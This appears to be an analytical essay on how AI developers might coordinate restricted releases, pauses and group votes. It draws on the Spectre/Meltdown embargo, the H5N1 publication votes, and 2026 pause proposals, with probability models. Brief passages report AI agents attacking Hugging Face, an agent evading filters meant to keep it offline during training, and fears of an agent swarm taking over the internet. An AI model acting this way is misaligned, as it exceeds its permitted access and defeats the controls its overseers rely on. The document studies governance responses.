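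The companies shared the secret in stages. Some chipmakers license Arm's technology and design their own processors around it. Only they could check those designs, so Arm told them within ten days. Chipmakers that use Arm's finished designs could take Arm's fixes, and Arm told them in January. Arm's chief marketing officer gave this account to the Senate in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018). Intel first worked with a small core group and told computer makers on 29 November, under a nondisclosure agreement.

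Meanwhile, other researchers were finding the same flaws. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel immediately. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) reports that the team waited nine days for a reply, then learned that Intel already knew. Several such teams joined the embargo instead of publishing, according to Communications of the ACM.

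The same Graz team had already given outsiders their best clue in mid-2017, when it wrote KAISER, a patch for the Linux operating system that hides most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. The team designed it for a lesser weakness and didn't realise it would also help to block Meltdown, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Linux is open source, so its developers had to work on the patch in public.

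On 1 January a blogger who didn't usually follow security pieced the story together in *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (python sweetness, 2018). Developers had accepted a change to the kernel's memory management in under three months, when such changes usually take many seasons, even though it could slow some tasks badly, by 50% in one simple test. Someone had removed comments from the code, and the main documentation was missing. People with Intel, Amazon and Google email addresses were following the discussion. The blogger concluded that companies were hiding a hardware flaw that threatened cloud computing, and was right about the embargo but wrong about the method of attack. The Register, a technology news site, ran the story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

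### Who learned from the news

US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC might have helped to prepare the country, but the companies at the centre of the embargo did not warn them. Both learned of the flaws on 3 January. Senator John Thune, who chaired the commerce committee, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) complained that a few Chinese customers had known before the government did, and asked whether a foreign state could have exploited the flaws.

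Amazon, Microsoft and Google had time to protect their cloud services before the flaws became public. Most smaller competitors with the same processors found out when everyone else did and had to start then. The embargo therefore gave the largest companies an advantage they hadn't necessarily sought. It also raises the separate question of whether a private group can legitimately decide who gets warned.

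In January 2018 the House energy and commerce committee sent nine questions to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when the two response teams had learned of the flaws, and whether the companies had considered the effects on hospitals, energy suppliers and other technology firms. The companies answered that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting them and that the embargo followed standard practice, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Google thought the affected companies should decide whether to tell the government, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* noted. None of the companies told the government before the flaws were public, though Intel (2018) wrote that it had planned to brief governments shortly before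 9 January.

Intel also argued that telling more people wouldn't have produced repairs sooner and would have made a leak more likely. It thought industrial control systems were at low risk because most can't run unfamiliar software. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the group small while engineers wrote the repairs, but the operators of those systems also had to test and install the repairs.

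Manion described the problems with fixes made in a hurry. Intel's updates made some machines unstable, and Microsoft's stopped some AMD computers from starting. One early fix for Windows 7 was worse than the original flaw, because it let any user take complete control of the computer. He attributed these failures mainly to the technology's complexity, and in some cases to lack of time. He also thought the surprise disclosure had distracted security staff from more pressing problems.

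He nevertheless called the process "reasonably successful". His main criticism was that the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. He knew of no leak from US-CERT or its sister government teams. Across tens of thousands of cases, CERT/CC itself had seen only a few leaks from the organisations it notified.

The harm the embargo prevented is harder to estimate. Intel had no sign that anyone had used the flaws before January. But Kim told the Senate that Arm had no way to detect whether someone had, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

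### Why the embargo held, and why it broke

The companies had little reason to break the agreement. Announcing the flaws early would have exposed a company's own customers before its repairs were ready. This was true even of Arm, which said that most chips based on its designs were unaffected, had it wanted to embarrass Intel. The companies also kept selling the affected processors, so secrecy cost them no revenue and, if anything, protected their sales at the expense of buyers who might have waited for a repaired design.

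They also had a deadline that none of the chipmakers controlled. Project Zero could publish when it expired, so a company that worked slowly risked having its flaw exposed before a fix was ready. Google extended the deadline, and the embargo lasted more than twice the usual 90 days, but everyone was always working towards a particular date.

The small number of members mattered too. Suppose that each organisation in the secret has a 0.5% chance of letting it out in any month, independently of the others. The chance that n organisations keep it for t months is

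(1 − 0.005)^(n × t)

Ten organisations have a 70% chance of keeping the secret for seven months, while fifty have a 17% chance. If ten know from the start and forty more learn only in the last month, the chance is 58%. This is why it made sense to tell people in stages, and why Manion advised shorter embargoes for larger groups. The companies could therefore have warned the government and smaller cloud providers a month ahead at a modest extra risk.

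The formula leaves out the repair itself, which ended this embargo. A company can keep its discussions private, but a change to Linux is public, and a rushed change leads people to ask why. Withholding the explanation made the Linux patch look more suspicious. Schneier also pointed out in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that processor repairs are harder to hide than ordinary software fixes because they need work from many companies. Independent discovery would probably have ended the secrecy soon anyway, since the researchers who found the same flaws had no obligation to keep quiet.

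The companies handled at least one later flaw differently. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm again gave early notice to the chipmakers with their own designs, but this time it also told the other affected chipmakers about a month before publication. Those chipmakers had learned of the original flaws only in January. Arm also sent its chief architect to brief the US Department of Homeland Security in advance. By then it had worked out which customers were affected, so it could warn them without telling everyone. The case suggests that the government and more customers could have been told sooner about the original flaws, although Arm had learned from that experience by the time it handled the fourth variant.

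Telling one government raises the question of which others to tell. Manion suggested choosing governments that could keep the secret and would use it only for defence. Microsoft already gave qualified governments five days' notice of flaws, but that notice would have come too late here because the secret came out six days early.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

The closest AI case is Project Glasswing, a consortium formed around Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company limited to members in April 2026. According to aicentral, members use the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and share technical information and good practice. Like the processor embargo, the project aimed to let defenders make repairs before attackers could use the same knowledge.

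Anthropic withheld the model itself, but announced that it existed and described its capabilities as far beyond those of any public system. It gave no access to anyone outside the consortium, including security teams that would have used the model for defence. Some critics saw the exclusive access as a possible antitrust violation.

The two cases also differ in who made the decision. The processor companies had to act together because any one of them could reveal the secret. Anthropic could withhold its model without anyone's agreement, but it couldn't stop another company from building an equally capable one. About a month after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed roughly as well as Mythos Preview in the British institute's hacking tests. By July, the White House was reportedly deciding who could use new models, so Anthropic no longer fully controlled who got access.

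Project Zero set a deadline for the chipmakers, but no outside party set one for Anthropic, and it's hard to see what that deadline would have been. Members can repair each flaw the model finds, but the model can keep finding new ones. The restriction is best understood as a head start for defenders, and its value depends on how much they repair before attackers get a comparable model.

### Holding back a model without a repair date

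If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, defenders with an ordinary 90-day repair period could probably use that head start to finish before anyone could download a comparable model. Repairs as slow as those for Spectre and Meltdown, which were still incomplete after seven months, might not be ready in time.

Other frontier developers may catch up sooner. Suppose four rivals each have a 10% chance a month of releasing a comparable model. The earlier formula, with 10% in place of 0.5%, gives a 28% chance that none has done so after three months and a 5% chance after seven. Their models may have safeguards that make them less useful to attackers, so these releases wouldn't necessarily end the head start. But the processor companies were unlikely to break the embargo because they had nothing to gain by doing so, whereas an AI developer gains customers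 by releasing first.

An agreement among all the frontier developers would lower that 10%, and there are few enough of them that one is possible. It would be a much greater burden than the processor embargo was, since each developer would have to give up sales for as long as it lasted. It would also leave out the makers of open-weight models. The Graz researchers could join the processor embargo because they too wanted the flaws repaired, but a company that has built a rival model may have no such reason to wait.

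Developers could still set a fixed term, perhaps holding a model back from general release for 90 days while defenders use it. Beforehand, they could name an outside tester to judge whether the most serious flaws have been repaired. If those flaws haven't been repaired by the deadline, the developers could extend the term once, with the tester's reasons published. The deadline would press defenders to hurry, as Project Zero's deadline pressed the chipmakers, and it would stop a developer from using security as an excuse to keep a model exclusive indefinitely.

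A fixed term works better when the danger is a list of flaws that someone can repair. If developers hold back a model because it helps with biological weapons, or because they can't tell whether it will obey them, waiting three months may not make anyone safer.

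## Agreeing to pause: the coordinated pausing scheme and the 2026 calls to slow down

When developers cannot fix a danger, they need another way to decide when to stop work and when to resume. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead calls it the most developed proposal for a pause.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

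Under the coordinated pausing scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it. Once notified, the other developers pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the risk. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

If only the developer that found the danger had to stop, it would fall behind its rivals because it had tested for it, and it might test less thoroughly next time. Requiring the others to stop too removes that penalty. It also stops rivals whose own tests missed the same capability. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each developer's tests have only a 50% chance of finding the danger. If the tests miss it independently, the chance that at least one developer finds it, and so all five stop,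 is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%.

The drawback of coordinated pausing is more needless pauses. If all five models are harmless but each developer's tests raise a false alarm 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that a false alarm stops everyone. The most alarming test result decides for the group, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic estimate decides. The trade-off seems reasonable if the investigation can clear up a false alarm within weeks. But a developer that has fallen behind also gains a reason to report a failure, since the leader would then have to stop too.

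Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in what makes a developer stop. Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself, and only public pressure pushes it to stop. Under a pausing agreement, the developers promise one another to stop when a model fails an evaluation. With a shared auditor, each developer signs a contract with the same outside body, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In the fourth version, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

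Voluntary pausing leaves the most optimistic developer free to continue. A pausing agreement binds that developer too, but developers still evaluate their own models, so they have the same motive to skew the results that banks had when they reported their own rates for Libor. With a shared auditor, developers no longer evaluate themselves. Felstead argues that firmer commitments between competitors also carry more antitrust risk, although a statute would largely remove it.

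### From a conditional promise to a call to slow down

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking every lab to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

Anthropic addressed that problem in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. It expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought that if it paused alone, this would only change which company was in front.

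On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The website lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,200. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company and believed that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

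Pachocki went further on 6 September, calling for voluntary slowdowns until labs had shared safety standards. Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people very well, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later models. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and Amodei thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

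Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Under this plan, he wrote, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

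In November Amodei again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is hard to square with Anthropic's June promise to join a pause. Anthropic could still mean the promise if a pause is merely infeasible, but if a pause is undesirable even when everyone joins, it isn't clear why Anthropic would join. thezvi wants Amodei to say which he believes.

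### How the other companies replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details still had to be worked out, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

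None of them committed his company to limiting the pace of its work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

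OpenAI's 22 November proposal for common limits based on perplexity hadn't produced an agreement either. The next day, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed deal and no public response from other labs. Amodei welcomed the measure a week later as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

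### The pauses companies actually took

Meanwhile, some developers had paused work on their own. In late July Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

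In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past the filters meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI later said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Late in September it also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than Astra in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

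Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights better against theft. It also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work.

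*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in late October, in the prospectus for its public share sale. The blogger believed that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He was less impressed by the sacrifice, since Anthropic kept releasing new products. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

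None of these pauses depended on a rival's. OpenAI cited its September pause as an example of a decision made without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. The blogger had dismissed Anthropic's June promise as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." So far he has been right about the promise, but companies have paused for weeks at a time without one. They did so mostly after their own models had alarmed them, and they decided for themselves when to resume.

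Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This resembles the part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme in which rivals also pause, but pausing was voluntary because no agreement required it.

### When proof that rivals have stopped is enough

How much an agreement must do depends on what each developer wants once its rivals have stopped. The table scores the outcomes for one developer, and higher scores are better.

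| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 4 | 1 |

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a joint pause (a payoff of 3 each) to a race (1 each). Proof that its rival has stopped won't persuade a developer with these payoffs to stop.

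Now suppose the developer fears its own next model so much that continuing alone is worth 2 to it instead of 4. It then prefers to stop if its rival stops, and needs only proof that the rival has stopped. In its June statement, Anthropic in effect claims to be in this position. If every frontier developer were, verification would be most of what a coordinated pause needs.

If even one developer is in the prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs a penalty. Cheating gains that developer 1 point, so the penalty has to be worth more than 2 points if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and more than 10 if they catch a tenth. Better inspection therefore allows smaller penalties. Nobody outside a company can see its scores, and a developer may claim to be frightened because that sounds responsible, so designing the agreement for the prisoner's dilemma seems safer.

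### Triggers, endings, judges and penalties

Anthropic's June essay argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The companies' own pauses had clear triggers, because something had already gone wrong. An incident is easy to recognise, but a pause triggered by one comes too late if the incident is the catastrophe. A capability test or a perplexity limit can trigger a pause earlier, so an agreement could sensibly use both kinds of trigger. Either a failed test or a serious incident at one member would then stop similar work at all of them.

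Agreeing on when a pause ends is harder. A fixed pause, like the six months requested in 2023, can expire before anyone has solved the problem, while one that lasts until models meet a safety threshold may never end if nobody knows how to show that they meet it. The developers could compromise on a fixed term that a judge can extend, as with the 90-day term suggested for restricted models. They would have to agree beforehand on what evidence would justify resuming, because once the pause begins, the developer with the most to gain from resuming will be inclined to consider the evidence sufficient.

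The judge can't be one of the developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's plan for this reason, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Karpf granted that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but thought this was a reason to regulate the companies rather than trust them. He has a point about judging, since a leader gains from a rule that freezes everyone's position. Who proposed the rule matters less if someone else applies it. OpenAI's November proposal has a bigger gap on this point. Diario TI reported that Altman and Brockman named neither a verifier nor a consequence for a lab that breaks the limits.

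In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) Karpf added that embedded evaluators differ from bank supervisors, who are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Without a government, developers could each deposit money that they would forfeit by cheating, or could threaten to resume if anyone cheats. The threat requires no deposit, but it fails in the case that matters most, when a developer has already published its weights or completed a run in which AI improves AI, because its rivals can't undo that by resuming.

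### What outsiders can check

*Pacing the Frontier* states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. The employees who signed it are well placed to know, but outsiders can already check some things.

An evaluator with access to a company's internal systems could presumably confirm whether a training run has begun. METR now has such access at Anthropic, so it might be able to confirm the January date, but it can't do the same for every rival. thezvi thinks the labs' promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. An agreement to pause could work with less than full access. The evaluator would need to see which large jobs are running on the company's chips and what they are for, without learning how the models work.

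Anyone with satellite images and building permits can find the largest data centres and estimate their electrical power. Those estimates show roughly how much computation a company could do, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Researchers have proposed chips that would report or limit their own use, but an agreement signed now would have to work with the chips already installed.

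Research is harder to monitor than training, because a new idea can fit in one person's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research, using inspectors employed by a technical body that the signatory countries might staff together. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors should have fewer places and people to watch. AI will probably automate much of the work, which would remove part of that advantage, since a company could then make progress with hardly any staff who might reveal it.

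Verification also gets harder the longer a pause lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries that join voluntarily, pay to monitor each other and might advance in secret. Cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until about month 19.

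A pause on training that doesn't limit chip purchases is safe only for a limited time, whatever its terms. Suppose that at the start a cheat would need eight months of secret work to overtake the frozen frontier, and that its computing power doubles every year. After one year it would need four months, and after two years, two. If the other side takes three months to notice and respond, the pause is safe for only about 17 months. If the cheat's methods also become twice as efficient each year, that falls to about eight and a half months.

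### Developers outside the agreement

Even if every American frontier developer kept an agreement to pause, developers elsewhere would be free to continue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Gan's model suggests that an American pause of more than seven months would not necessarily give China the lead, because a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

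Suppose that a follower is seven months behind and normally keeps pace with the leader, half through its own research and half through learning from the leader. Suppose also that the learning slows in proportion to the remaining gap. If the leader stops, the follower needs

2 × 7 × ln 2 ≈ 9.7 months

to catch up. For a follower four months behind, the same calculation gives about five and a half months. The extra time depends on secrecy, because a follower that stole the leader's weights would close the gap at once. Anthropic's decision to spend its delay on protecting its weights makes sense for this reason too.

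If the members pause because a model has shown a dangerous skill, an outsider will probably develop a model with the same skill before the year is out, and may publish its weights. The members would have to use the months before then to prepare defences against other people's models, such as repaired software or better screening for biological weapons, as well as safeguards on their own.

Some commentators think the United States could slow down without waiting for anyone else. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's larger plan puts international coordination first. thezvi believes the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants the government to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, which would slow a trailing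 country's own research. These arguments are strongest for a pause of a few months and much weaker for one of several years, unless China joins.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government showed much interest in joining in September. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. That reading is understandable given Amodei's support for export controls, because a Chinese developer would be agreeing to stop while its rivals kept the better chips. Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could one day carry the notices that coordinated pausing requires, though neither side has promised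 to stop work when it receives one.

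## Voting on an irreversible step: the H5N1 papers

When a pause ends, or a developer proposes something new, some members of a group will want to go ahead and others won't. A vote is the obvious way to settle this. In 2011 and 2012 a US advisory board voted on whether two journals should publish studies of H5N1, a dangerous flu virus, in full. A paper can't be taken back once it is published, so the board faced much the same choice as developers deciding whether to post a model's weights.

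By January 2012, the bird flu H5N1 had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, though some scientists thought this exaggerated the death rate because nobody counted the mild cases. The virus didn't spread easily between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

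### From a unanimous no to a divided yes

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that others could misuse. It had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. But years earlier a group of journals had agreed to screen papers for this danger and seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues cite that agreement as an informal custom that may have helped counter the unilateralist's curse.

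In December 2011 the board recommended that neither journal publish in full. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board said the journals could report the findings but should leave out the details needed to repeat the work, which only selected scientists would receive. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, agreed. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that both journals held their papers back, although the advice wasn't binding. In January flu researchers declared a 60-day halt to this kind of research, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes it as lasting a year.

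The World Health Organization held a meeting on the studies in February. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The H5N1 researchers had presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

On 29 and 30 March the members read the new versions, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. They unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, provided that he first clarified some scientific points. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

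NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought nobody could soon misuse the revised papers, because the altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to withhold useful information.

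The six dissenters concluded from the same paper by Fouchier that his viruses did appear to be both, so the paper could directly help someone endanger the public in the near term. They were also less hopeful about the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and attention to the laboratory mutations could then distract officials from the ones that mattered. Existing surveillance was also poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

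The board was probably less enthusiastic about full publication than the 12 votes suggest. Redaction, its first choice, had turned out to be impractical. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good way to pass the details internationally to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. US export-control law would also have prevented the sharing, and one member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction, according to CTV News. AI developers could avoid being pushed to one extreme or the other if they prepared intermediate options, such as access for vetted defenders, before anyone had to vote.

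The voting rule also affected the outcome. Fouchier's paper received 12 of 18 votes, or two thirds, enough under a simple majority. If the board had required four fifths, the paper would have needed 15 votes and the dissenters would have blocked it.

### Five rules for five developers

Suppose that the five developers in the running example vote on a step and all accept the result. Each votes yes if its own estimate of the step's value is above zero. When the true value V is −1, a developer wrongly votes yes with probability 0.159, and the chance that a simple majority does so is the chance of three, four or five mistaken votes:

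10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ ≈ 0.031

The same method gives the other rules. The last column of the table assumes that half of all proposed steps are harmful.

| Yes votes needed | Harmful step passes (V = −1) | Beneficial step held (V = +1) | Best rule when a harmful go-ahead is this many times as bad as a needless hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (anyone may act) | 58% | 0.01% | Less than 1/149 |
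| Two | 18% | 0.3% | 1/149 to 1/5.3 |
| Three (simple majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1/5.3 to 5.3 |
| Four (supermajority) | 0.3% | 18% | 5.3 to 149 |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% | More than 149 |

The thresholds in the last column come from the cases where two rules disagree. Requiring three votes and requiring four give different results only if exactly three developers vote yes. Two of those votes cancel the two noes, which leaves one extra yes, and a yes is 0.841/0.159 = 5.3 times as likely for a beneficial step as for a harmful one. Blocking the step is therefore right only if the harm would be more than 5.3 times as bad as the missed benefit. If four vote yes and one votes no, three extra yes votes remain and the odds are 5.3³, or 149 to one, so a lone objector should prevail only if the harm would be more than 149 times as bad as the missed benefit.

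If one proposal in ten is harmful, both thresholds rise ninefold, to about 48 and 1,340. For a step that gains 10 if it goes well and loses 100 if it goes badly, requiring four votes out of five is the best rule if half of such proposals are harmful, but a simple majority is enough if one in ten is. A group that can't agree on how common harmful proposals are will have trouble agreeing on a voting rule.

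The average of the five estimates is wrong only 1.3% of the time. A simple majority makes more mistakes because a vote discards how strongly each developer feels. But a developer has less to gain by exaggerating in a vote. Reporting an absurdly low risk can pull the average down, but it doesn't give the developer more than one vote.

The table's figures also depend on the developers' errors being independent. If half of the variance in those errors is shared, a simple majority lets the harmful step through 11% of the time, a four-of-five rule about 5%, and unanimity 1.5%. The H5N1 vote shows how misleading the assumption of independence can be. If the 18 members had been as reliable as the developers in the model, and their errors independent, a 12–6 split would have made the odds about 22,000 to one that publication was right. Nobody on the board can have felt that sure. The members' errors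 were probably not independent, since they had all read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings, and the same board had unanimously taken the opposite position in December.

That reversal points to another weakness. A group can vote again on an irreversible step it has rejected, but not on one it has approved. If the developers vote five times on the same harmful step, with fresh errors each time, a simple majority will approve it at least once about 15% of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the outcome depends on the most optimistic vote instead of the most optimistic developer. Requiring four yes votes lowers the figure to about 1.4%. The group could also refuse to vote again without new evidence, which the NSABB did have in March.

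### When members stop voting their own evidence

So far each developer has voted according to its own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that a sensible member of a group that requires unanimity may vote against their own evidence, even if everyone wants the same outcome. They modelled a jury that can convict only if every member votes guilty. A juror's vote then changes the verdict only when all the others have voted guilty. If those votes reflect what the others saw, the defendant is probably guilty, so even a juror who privately leans towards innocence votes to convict. But if all the jurors reason this way, their votes reveal much less about what they saw.

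The same thing can happen to the five developers. Suppose each knows only whether its own tests came out well or badly, the tests are right 84% of the time, and a harmful go-ahead is ten times as bad as a needless hold. Under unanimity, a developer with bad results can change the outcome only if the other four vote yes. If those four votes reflect good results, the odds are 149 to one that the step is beneficial, and the developer should vote yes despite its own results. But if every developer always did this, the tests wouldn't affect the decision. In the model's stable outcome, a developer with bad results votes yes about 20% of the time.

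If some developers vote dishonestly under the unanimity rule, the harmful step passes 0.35% of the time, compared with 0.01% if everyone votes honestly, and the group still needlessly holds about half of the beneficial steps. If four votes of five are enough and everyone votes honestly, the harmful step passes 0.3% of the time and the group holds 18% of the beneficial steps. Unanimity is therefore slightly worse at stopping harm and much worse at letting good steps through. At these stakes, nobody gains by voting dishonestly under the four-vote rule. The vote of a developer with bad results changes the outcome only when three others have voted yes and one has voted no. The odds that the step is beneficial are then 5.3 to one, which is too low to justify a yes vote when the harm would be ten times as bad as the loss from waiting.

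Adding members to a group that must decide unanimously can make it less safe. With ten developers instead of five, the harmful step passes about 0.55% of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that when juries must be unanimous, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may also rise with the number of jurors.

People do vote like this to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three or six people on a jury-like decision, under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. A model in which people tend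 towards the better choice but make mistakes can explain both results. A single mistaken or stubborn vote to acquit is enough to stop a unanimous conviction, so a unanimous group may be safer in practice than the theory suggests.

Later experiments support the milder version. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and also found strategic voting, but generally less than the theory predicts. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found strategic voting even when they didn't tell participants how reliable the evidence was. This is closer to the position of AI developers, who wouldn't know how reliable one another's tests were.

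Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that real jurors can talk before they vote, and that a divided jury usually produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Adding either feature to the model can make honest voting sensible again. Developers would certainly talk, but it is less clear that they would talk frankly. Feddersen said in an article for his business school (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

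### Members who sell their consent or veto a rival

A veto is also worth money, because its holder can charge for consent. Suppose that one of five developers wants to take a step that everyone privately considers beneficial. The step would earn it between nothing and $1 billion, and the other four, who each have a veto, consider every amount in that range equally likely. Each of the four separately names a price for its consent. A single veto holder would do best by asking for $500 million, and the step would go ahead half the time. With four, the stable outcome is that each asks for $200 million, or $800 million in total, so the step goes ahead only one time in five. On average, the four together also collect less than a single veto holder would.

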